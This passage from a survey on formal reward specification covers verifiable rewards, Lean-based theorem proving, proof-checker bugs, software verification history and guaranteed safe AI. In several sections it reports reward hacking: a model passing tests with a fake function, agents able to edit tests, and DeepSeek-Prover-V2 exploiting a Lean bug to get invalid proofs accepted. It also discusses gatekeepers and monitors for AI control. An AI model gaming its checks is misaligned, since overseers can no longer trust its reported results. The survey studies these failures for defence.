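Several groups, mostly outside the large AI companies, have combined formal reward specification with preference learning. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents an algorithm that learns a reward machine by asking a teacher which of two sequences of events is better. The algorithm provably finds the smallest correct machine, but it needs a known, finite list of possible events and a teacher who checks each proposed machine, supplies a counterexample if it is wrong, and never gives contradictory answers. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on about a quarter of pairs, so as a group they would not meet the last requirement.

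Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, start from the risk that people may prefer an unsafe option because they can't judge its safety. An engineer writes the safety requirements as a formula, and comparisons determine only how much weight each part gets. For a rule with two parts, the score of a run is

min(w₁·r₁, w₂·r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the margins by which the run meets each part, negative if it fails, and the weights are positive. If a car keeps 2 metres inside the track limits but exceeds the speed limit by 5 km/h, r₂ is −5, and no choice of weights can make the score positive. An unsafe run therefore never outranks a safe one, whatever people prefer. The researchers tested the method on a simple robot navigation task and on Formula 1 race data.

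Software can also make the comparisons instead of people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) had a language model write step-by-step driving instructions, turned each answer into an automaton, and used a model checker to count how many traffic rules it satisfied. The answer that satisfied more rules became the preferred one for DPO. Fine-tuning raised the share of rules satisfied from 60 percent to above 90 percent. This method needs no human labeller, but someone must again supply the propositions and the model of the environment.

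The closest approach from a leading AI company is the work of Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, whose co-authors include Joshua Achiam of Safety Gym. They break a safety policy into propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", and write rules for which combinations are best. A language model estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true, and these estimates are added, with fitted weights, to the score from an ordinary reward model:

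total reward = preference reward + w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + …

The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety judgements. The two were about equally safe, but the model trained on human judgements refused harmless requests more often.

These rules contain no temporal operators and carry no guarantee, but the language model serves as a labelling function for text that no programmer could label with ordinary code. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the model's instructions. The largest model they tried as a grader judged 94 percent of propositions correctly, and the smallest 44 percent.

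## Rewards checked by tests and proof checkers

Mu and colleagues needed a language model to judge whether an answer contained a short apology, but ordinary software can check whether a sum is right or whether a program runs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models using such checks. *Visual-RFT* (2025) defines this method as replacing the trained reward model of preference training with a direct verification function. Formal checks did enter mainstream reinforcement learning in this way, and some are as strict as any in the literature on shields or temporal logic.

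### From pass or fail to a better policy

In a well-known example, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a language model problems in mathematics, programming and logic and calculated the rewards by fixed rules (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward of equal weight depended only on whether the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer.

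The model wrote 16 answers to each question. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compared each answer's reward r_i with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format. The format reward is then the same for every answer, so it cancels out. The remaining rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage A of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73.

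| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on how far one update can go. A correct answer has a larger effect when most of the group is wrong. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the program has to handle such groups separately, as *Scene-R1* (2025) notes. PPO needs a second network to estimate an answer's expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes group-relative methods as widely adopted.

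*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explains that the method gives every token (a word or part of one) in an answer the same advantage. This is crude, because an answer that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out gets full credit for both.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained on these rewards alone, still improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the reward did not penalize. When the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language in the later model, DeepSeek-R1, its performance dropped slightly.

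### AlphaProof

A proof checker can show that the reasoning behind an answer is sound, which a matching final answer doesn't. In Lean, the most widely used proof checker in this research, a user writes a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a component called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write such proofs.

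In AlphaProof, the state is Lean's list of known facts and remaining goals, and an action is a tactic, a short command that changes the list. For example, one tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. The agent receives −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts, so if P takes three more tactics and Q takes seven, the return is −7, not −10. The reward is a hand-written number, and the formal part is Lean's check of whether the proof is complete.

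Training needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. DeepMind's researchers fine-tuned a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. The model turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem. The translations were often wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the model correctly translated 60 percent of 50 typical IMO problems on its first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems among them.

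Mistranslations hardly mattered for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. A neural network guided the search for proofs, then learned to predict the tactics in the successful ones. Failed attempts were not used to update the network. Finally, standard Lean verified each complete proof, and a further command confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

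The 2024 IMO problems had to be translated accurately, so experts did it by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days, during which AlphaProof trained on variants of the problem. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

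### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward, which was 1 if Lean accepted the whole proof and 0 if it didn't. Most attempts at hard theorems fail, so the model has little to learn from. The problem is similar to that of the robot arm that almost never put the right cube in the right place.

Their remedy was to split theorems into stages. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, planned each proof in English and wrote a Lean outline of the intermediate claims, each ending in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A smaller model then tried to prove the claims one by one. When it proved them all, the researchers joined the pieces into a full proof and paired it with the English plan. The main model trained on a few hundred such examples before reinforcement learning, in which it wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems per round.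 Early in reinforcement learning, a further reward penalised proofs that left out claims from the plan. A reward machine also divides a task into stages, but here a language model defined them, so nobody had to do it by hand.

The table shows the percentage of problems each system solved in several collections of competition problems. AlphaProof used a corrected version of the school problems, so the figures in that column aren't strictly comparable. A TPU is Google's AI chip.

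| System and effort per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past IMO problems | University competition (Putnam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, largest reported effort | 88.9 | not reported | 5.3 |
| AlphaProof, 2 minutes on one TPU | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| AlphaProof, 500 TPU-days of extra training | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

### From competitions to open problems

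By late 2026, models had moved beyond competition problems. In August, OpenAI released its model Astra's results on ten open problems. Astra also wrote a Lean certificate for each argument, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September, an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that this was the last item on a list of 100 theorems that had served as a benchmark for 20 years.

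In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), it came without a paper for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean's users certified it within a day. Such a check doesn't explain why the theorem is true, but a reward can be assigned without that explanation.

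These announcements are about proofs, and they don't establish how much of the models' ability comes from training with Lean as the reward. They do show that leading AI companies will use a demanding formal language when it gets them something they want. Making proofs easier to produce should also make software easier to verify.

### Why these checks spread

Answers, programs and proofs are made of symbols, so a checker can read them directly, without the labelling function that a robot would need. Checking them also does not require a model of the world, as a shield does. Lean is the environment in which AlphaProof acts, and Hubert and colleagues compare proving theorems to a single-player game in a perfect simulator.

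Yang, Littman and Carbin's theorem about temporal logic isn't an obstacle either, because it still allows finitary objectives to be learned. DeepSeek's researchers capped answers at 32,768 tokens, and later at 65,536, so giving a correct answer within the cap is a finitary objective.

Most of the specifications also existed already. Competition organisers had published answers to their problems, programming contests had test cases, and volunteers had built Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and theorems, for their own purposes. This left reinforcement learning researchers with little specification work, as when they used the scores of Atari games as rewards.

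The checks take little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. People compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues at about 1,000 an hour. At that rate, judging 5.3 million answers would take more than 5,000 hours, and a mathematical argument takes longer to judge than a clip. Training as a whole can still take a great deal of compute. AlphaProof's main phase used about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the problems took about 100,000 more, which Hubert and colleagues say is probably beyond most academic groups.

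Finally, the reward is nearly the same as the benchmark score. A model trained to get competition answers right is then tested on competition answers, so the improvement appears in a score that the whole field follows. Temporal logic formulas had no such score. This probably mattered a great deal, but its effect can't be separated from that of the technical advantages, because mathematics and programming offer both.

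Reliability was a reason too. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

### Specification or automatic grading?

It is debatable whether this counts as formal reward specification. The case is clearest with Lean. A theorem has an exact mathematical meaning, the person who states it need not know a proof, and the checker accepts any valid proof, even one nobody has thought of. The theorem therefore fits the definition of a formal specification, and the reward follows from it automatically.

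The opposite view is that these systems only check answers. Comparing a number with an answer key requires only an equality test. More importantly, the reward depends on the finished work, not on how the agent behaved while producing it. Temporal logic was meant for requirements such as "keep the valve open for three seconds" or "never enter the conference room while it is occupied", which no check of a final answer can express.

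| Check | What someone has to write | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The correct answer | The model's answer matches it |
| Unit tests | Inputs and expected outputs | The program works on those inputs |
| Proof checker | A theorem | The theorem is true in every case it covers |

Both views are right about different checks. A theorem stated in Lean formally specifies an output. A set of tests is a specification that omits most cases, and an answer key is only a means of grading. None of these checks specifies how an agent should act, so the success of verifiable rewards is weak evidence of whether researchers would adopt formal rules for conduct.

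### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that returns "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for everything else passes all three tests. A function that accepts every multiple of four also passes, although it wrongly accepts 1900. The first is a cheat and the second an ordinary mistake, but both get the full reward, and training makes both more likely. More tests help, especially if the model can't see them, but a finite list never covers every year.

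An agent that can edit files has another option, which is to change the tests. This is where temporal logic could be useful for language models. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues checked written driving plans against traffic rules, and the same approach could apply to the log of a programming agent's actions:

G(not edits_tests) and G(edits_code → (not submits U tests_pass))

Under this specification, the agent must never change the tests, and after any change to the code it must not submit its work until the tests have passed. Apart from a failure state, the automaton only has to track whether the code has changed since the last successful test. Labelling is also easier than for a robot, since the operating system can record which files the agent writes to and which commands it runs.

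But engineers can get much of this without formal logic. File permissions can protect the tests, and a short script can rerun them before accepting the work. A formula is more attractive when there are many rules about the order of events. It would still miss the fake leap-year function, whose author could follow both rules.

### Flaws in the proof checker

Proof checkers are much harder to exploit than tests, but a model trained with reinforcement learning has done it. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) describes at least three invalid proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The model had learned to combine a certain command with a certain change of type, which made Lean 4.9.0 skip the kernel's check without reporting an error. The bug was in the software around the kernel, and newer versions had already fixed it.

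Two of the three proofs came from the smaller version of the model. Ren and colleagues had reported that this version solved 13 university problems that the larger one couldn't, often with an unusual technique involving the sizes of sets. They described this as the unexpected discovery of a skill. Rute noted that the same technique can also trigger the bug. Listing the axioms behind each proof, as DeepMind did for AlphaProof, would have exposed the problem.

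GasStationManager (2025) concludes in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that a model that explores enough will find any flaw in its checker. Lean has had other flaws. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, that relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they released a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug. Lean's release notes describe another kernel bug that allowed a false proof, which an independent checker also accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a flaw in how Lean splits up text to make version 4.33.1 accept a nonsense proof.

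People found some of these bugs by looking for them, so not all of them are evidence of what training produces. Experts disagree about the danger. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof would survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Both expect models to cheat. Max thinks training pressure will produce cheats subtle enough to last that long. Thomas thinks people will find them sooner, because any such proof must pass through a plain exported file that can be inspected in many ways.

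Using several proof checkers is safer than using one, because a bug in a single checker is then not enough to get a false proof accepted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several programs, written in different languages, accepted the exported proof.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

A perfect checker still accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. Rute lists common mistakes in benchmark problems. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A careless translation into Lean can therefore make a true problem false or a hard one trivial. Some translations contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved.

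Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu's *ProofGate* measured both kinds of failure. The kernel accepted all 438 proofs that DeepSeek had released for miniF2F, but an automatic comparison with the original problems flagged 15.2 percent of the test items as mismatched. The comparison only roughly measures similarity between texts, though its result was within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on experts' judgements.

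The problem persists with much stronger models. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena blog quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

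Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before anyone trusts AI-written Lean code. They were comparatively easy to apply to Alpöge's code for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. A new requirement for software or a robot has no statement that experts have already vetted. Max and Thomas argue that people should treat definitions as warily as new axioms, since one wrong definition can make a long, valid proof meaningless.

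### Work that no program can check

Even in mathematics, some problems are awkward to state formally. Ren and colleagues left geometry, combinatorics and counting problems out of their AIME set because the Lean versions would have been cumbersome.

DeepSeek's researchers went back to learned rewards for open-ended requests, such as advice or a letter, where there is no theorem to state. They trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using DeepSeek-V3 to judge which was more helpful, and another on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, they used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

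## Formal verification of software and hardware: an earlier record of adoption

Proof checkers existed long before anyone used them as a source of rewards. Computer scientists have tried since the 1960s to prove that programs meet their specifications. Most working programmers have ignored this work, but chip designers have long used such proofs. The difference gives some idea of when engineers will consider a guarantee worth the effort.

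### The dispute of 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other and reuse it. One proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. They thought nobody would read thousands of lines of logic about a payroll program, so its proof could never earn that trust.

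Their other objections apply whether or not anyone reads the proofs. People's idea of what a program should do is informal, so turning it into a formal program takes an informal step that no proof covers. Real specifications are also long, peculiar and always changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof about one version of a program might not hold for another that differs by a single line.

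Some practitioners were relieved. Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that the paper explained why not to look for formal proofs of the company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied in another *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later said that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He thought it offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters.

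The argument about readers is much weaker now that a proof checker can verify every line of a long proof. People still need to trust the checker and examine the statement being proved, but they don't have to read the proof itself. The objections about informal wishes and changing specifications have held up better.

### Chips after 1994

In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because a table inside the chip lacked five entries. Intel estimated that the fault affected one random division in nine billion, so ordinary testing had little chance of finding it. The company set aside $475 million, mainly to replace chips. It then used formal verification on the arithmetic circuits of later processors, and for the Core i7 of 2008 made it the main check on the units that execute instructions.

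Division suits formal verification because its definition is short and doesn't change, and because a manufacturer can't easily repair a circuit it has sold. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) quotes respondents who saw virtually no gap between research and practice at hardware companies.

### seL4

Software took longer. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009, its developers proved that its C code behaves as an abstract specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long in the proof checker Isabelle. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the effort at two person-years for designing and writing the kernel, 11 for proving it correct and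 nine for research and better tools.

Early use of the kernel had exposed 16 defects, and verifying the C code exposed another 144. But the proof did not cover the start-up and assembly code, and it assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked. The developers later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled program matched the C code.

Their experience with changes partly confirms the 1979 warning. Adjusting the proof for a new system call that combined existing ones took them less than a week. Another feature changed less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and re-verification took about a person-year.

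### What the HACMS attackers could do

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in HACMS, a programme to build vehicles that resist hacking. It hired a "red team" of professional attackers and gave them the source code, the design documents and six weeks for each attempt.

| Stage | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Original quadcopter | The attackers took control of it in flight |
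| End of phase 1 | Quadcopter with rewritten software | They could not break in |
| End of phase 2 | Quadcopter and an unmanned helicopter | They could not break in remotely |
| End of phase 2, second test | The same, with full control of one Linux partition on board | They destroyed the camera software there but could not escape or disturb the flight |

Six weeks without a break-in doesn't prove that a vehicle is secure, and the rules excluded physical attacks. The original quadcopter also had almost no security, so some of the improvement came from ordinary measures such as rejecting unauthenticated messages. The second test is better evidence that the proofs helped, because the attackers started inside the vehicle with administrator rights and seL4 still kept them away from the flight controls. The test also shows how to save effort, since the engineers never verified the camera software.

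Fisher and colleagues hoped the military would start requiring proofs in its contracts. Suppliers would then have to learn the methods and could reuse them for products such as pacemakers.

### Amazon, Facebook and cheaper checks

Some large companies adopted formal methods without a customer demanding them, but they chose methods that took less effort. Engineers at Amazon Web Services used model checking, in which software explores the states that a design can reach, to find rare errors in their distributed systems, which are so large that a one-in-a-million event happens every second. One developer avoided the words "formal methods" and presented the technique to colleagues as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". Fisher and colleagues think this wording helped its adoption.

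Facebook's tool Infer checks code changes only for null pointer errors and resource leaks. It analyses a change in less than ten minutes, and programmers must deal with its findings before they can submit the change. Its guarantee is far weaker than seL4's, but programmers get it without writing a proof.

### What the experts blamed

Garavel and colleagues invited 170 formal methods experts to take their survey, and 130 replied. About 64 percent called the effect of formal methods on industrial software development a partial success, and 29 percent called it a partial failure. Respondents could each choose up to 12 factors that limit adoption.

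| Limiting factor | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods don't fit into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| The methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers don't want to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Costs are too high, with no immediate benefit in sight | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |

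The low ranking of cost is surprising given the figures for seL4. These respondents had built their careers on formal methods, and a manager who had rejected them might have ranked the reasons differently. The complaints about training and tools are more convincing, because many respondents teach the courses and write the tools, and so are partly criticizing their own work.

### When engineers paid for proof

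Costly failures encouraged adoption mainly when the company responsible had to pay for them. Intel paid for its faulty chips. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, a missing check in the widely used OpenSSL library, let attackers steal secret keys from other people's computers. Fisher and colleagues observe that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for such flaws and suggest that liability could make verification a good investment.

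Verification also takes less work when the specification is short and stable. CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, took three person-years. A compiler is correct if the compiled program behaves like the original, and no definition of a correct microkernel is that short. CompCert's design also helped, because each stage of the compiler could be proved correct separately.

Regulators or a single powerful buyer can create demand where the market doesn't. Makers of aircraft software already pay for expensive certification, and could spend some of that money on proofs. Regulation can also hold newer methods back. One survey respondent complained that some industrial standards still refer to formal methods from the 1980s.

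Where none of this applied, the tools had to require little effort to use, as Infer did. These conditions come from a handful of successes, though, and nobody has counted the projects that met them but still relied on testing.

### What AI has done to the cost

In 2026, AI agents took over much of the work of writing proofs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching. They proved, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The project took 102 days, including work on the general framework, and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions plus cloud machine rental.

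Both researchers had helped build FSCQ, a verified file system that took just under five person-years. xv6 contains a file system too, and its proof also covers several processors running at once, interrupts and power failures.

| Software | Lines of code | Lines of proof and definitions | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 7,500 | 200,000 | 11 person-years, plus 9 for research and tools |
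| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.27 million, plus 0.33 million generated by tools | Two researchers over 102 days |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 | 237,000 | About a week of an agent's work and a few days of human review for each new algorithm |

The comparison with seL4 is rough. The xv6 theorem doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another, whereas the seL4 team proved that their kernel prevents such leaks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also leading experts who designed the proof strategy and sent the agents 6,058 prompts. Even so, the difference in labour is too large for these caveats to explain.

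The proofs haven't become shorter. The part about the xv6 kernel alone has about 109 lines of proof for every line of code, compared with 27 for seL4. But agents write these proofs and Rocq, another proof checker, checks them, so their length matters much less than it did.

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) translate the Rust code of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, into Lean and have agents prove it correct. One component of one algorithm first took them about six months. They now need about a week, plus review, to specify, write and verify an entire additional algorithm. They decline to calculate a productivity gain because their tools improved over the same period.

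Smaller projects provide similar evidence. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), one expert directed agents that moved CompCert and its proof from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions gave technical direction, but the agents had a finished proof to follow. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that turning a human-written proof into 1,938 lines of Isabelle cost $139, or about 7 cents a line.

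AI has also weakened the old rule against verifying existing code. Fisher and colleagues gave that advice because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. Nobody had designed xv6 for verification, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in it beyond fixing the 11 bugs they found. One bug had survived because developers had tested xv6 only in an emulator, which turns on a hardware setting that the official specification leaves off.

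### Writing the right specification

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help if the specification is wrong or incomplete. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification, and a tool proved all 49,280 conditions it generated. One encoder still worked for only one set of parameters, because nobody had specified the property it violated. Catching such errors required test data, trials with other software and human review.

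Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny, another language with a built-in verifier, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that the result contain no duplicates and that, for every x,

x in result → (x in list 1 and x in list 2)

Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The implication has to hold in both directions, so that every shared element must also appear in the result.

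The mistake was exposed by an automatic test, which takes an input with a known correct output, replaces that output with a wrong one and checks whether the specification rejects it. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3], but the faulty specification also accepts []. The test still depends on someone supplying correct examples, and on wrong outputs that resemble real mistakes.

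Software can make it easier to ask users what a program should do. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they produce different outputs, and has the user pick the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent, though only on small benchmark problems.

The xv6 theorem has a gap like the one in the empty-list example, since a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich dealt with this by running the system and watching it print. To know what the theorem means, a reader has to understand 4,627 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. That is far fewer than 1.6 million lines, but still a lot to review.

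Ho and colleagues had an advantage because standards bodies had already published what most of their algorithms must compute. They translated each standard into Lean as closely as they could, ideally line by line, so that people could compare the two. They then ran the Lean version on official test data. For the French railway's payroll, with its 3,000 pay rates, someone would first have to write such a standard and keep it up to date.

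## Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

Some AI safety researchers want proofs to cover much more than software. Before a powerful AI system changed the settings of a power grid, for example, it would have to supply evidence that the change was safe, and a separate program would check that evidence. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the boldest claim for this idea, arguing that advanced AI would soon make such proofs feasible and that no other path could guarantee control of artificial general intelligence.

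A year later, they and 15 other researchers described a broader family of approaches, which they called guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* begins with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a better theory of bridges. The researchers want developers of the riskiest AI systems to provide evidence of safety similar in quality to what engineers now have for bridges.

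### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system needs three components besides the AI. The world model predicts what would happen if someone acted on the AI's output. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier determines how well the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

In the formal definition, the specification is a function ψ(π, m) that gives a number between 0 and 1 for each policy π and world model m. The verifier computes this number, or a range that contains it, and the system qualifies if the result falls within limits that people have set. For each state and action, the world model may return a set of probability distributions, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has exactly one.

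Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir, ψ is the probability that the reservoir doesn't overflow in the next day, and the limit is 0.999. The world model contains several rainfall forecasts because nobody knows which is best. Under these forecasts, the AI's plan has an overflow risk of 0.01 to 0.05 percent. The verifier returns a range of 0.9995 to 0.9999, so the plan passes. If the risk were 0.2 percent under even one forecast, the range would extend down to 0.998 and the plan would fail.

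A gatekeeper lets an AI's outputs reach the world only if the verifier has approved them. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. In the original plan of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the gatekeeper was also an AI, built to assess the consequences of another agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed limits.

### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

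| Component | A low level | A middle level | The highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | 4: logic in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
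| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: testing that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

"Guaranteed" therefore includes assurances that fall short of certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues consider verifiers at levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Level 8 is still a form of testing, but one that can calculate how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound, not necessarily zero, on the probability of failure. They see little need for level 10 when there is a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that no person could follow.

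One system can also use models at different levels. For example, engineers might have an excellent model of a car's sensors but only a rough model of the people around it.

### A self-driving car

The paper sketches eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Its self-driving car example best shows how the parts fit together. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ordered by priority, so the car may cross a lane marking to avoid hitting someone. The world model describes the car, the road, the weather and the other road users. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with fewer rules to satisfy and weaker assumptions about the world.

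In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from a pedestrian crossing. Its neural network proposes to hold that speed for another second, which would leave it 10 metres from the crossing. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration. If a is always 6 metres per second squared in the world model, the car needs 8.3 metres to stop and the gatekeeper accepts the plan. If the model allows for a wet road, with a anywhere from 4 to 6, the car might need 12.5 metres, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan and the car brakes immediately.

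The model allows for the person at the kerb stepping out or staying put, and the car must be able to stop in either case, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to predict what the person will do.

The monitors matter if the model is wrong, but they sometimes reveal the mistake too late. On ice, a might be only 3, and the car would need 16.7 metres to stop. From 20 metres away it would still stop in time. If it had begun to brake 15 metres away, which is safe according to the model, the monitor would detect the ice only once the car was sliding towards the crossing.

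### Old parts in a new design

Each component has a forerunner in formal reinforcement learning.

| Component | Forerunner | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The abstraction behind a shield | AI helps to build it, and it can include doubt about its own accuracy |
| Specification | A temporal logic formula | It can also compare an outcome with what would otherwise have happened |
| Verifier | The software that computes a shield | AI searches for the proof and a small program checks it |
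| Gatekeeper | The shield itself | It can check a whole plan, design or program as well as a single action |

Some of the authors had worked on the older methods. Alessandro Abate co-wrote DeepLTL and, with Joar Skalse, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Sanjit Seshia co-wrote the 2014 paper by Sadigh and colleagues that derived rewards from LTL formulas. They and their co-authors trace the three-part structure to a problem-solving program published in 1961.

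The main change is that Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write most of the model, suggest specifications and find the proofs, while people audit the results. Engineers had to write a shield's abstraction by hand, which was feasible for a water tank or a grid. The first shields' guarantee also no longer held if the environment did something the abstraction ruled out. Under the new proposal, designers are supposed to estimate how wrong the model might be and include that in the guarantee.

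The specification can still contain learned parts. At level 4, a neural network determines whether a concept such as "injured" applies to a real situation, which is the same labelling problem that reward machines have. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable AI optimises against it.

### World models that people can check

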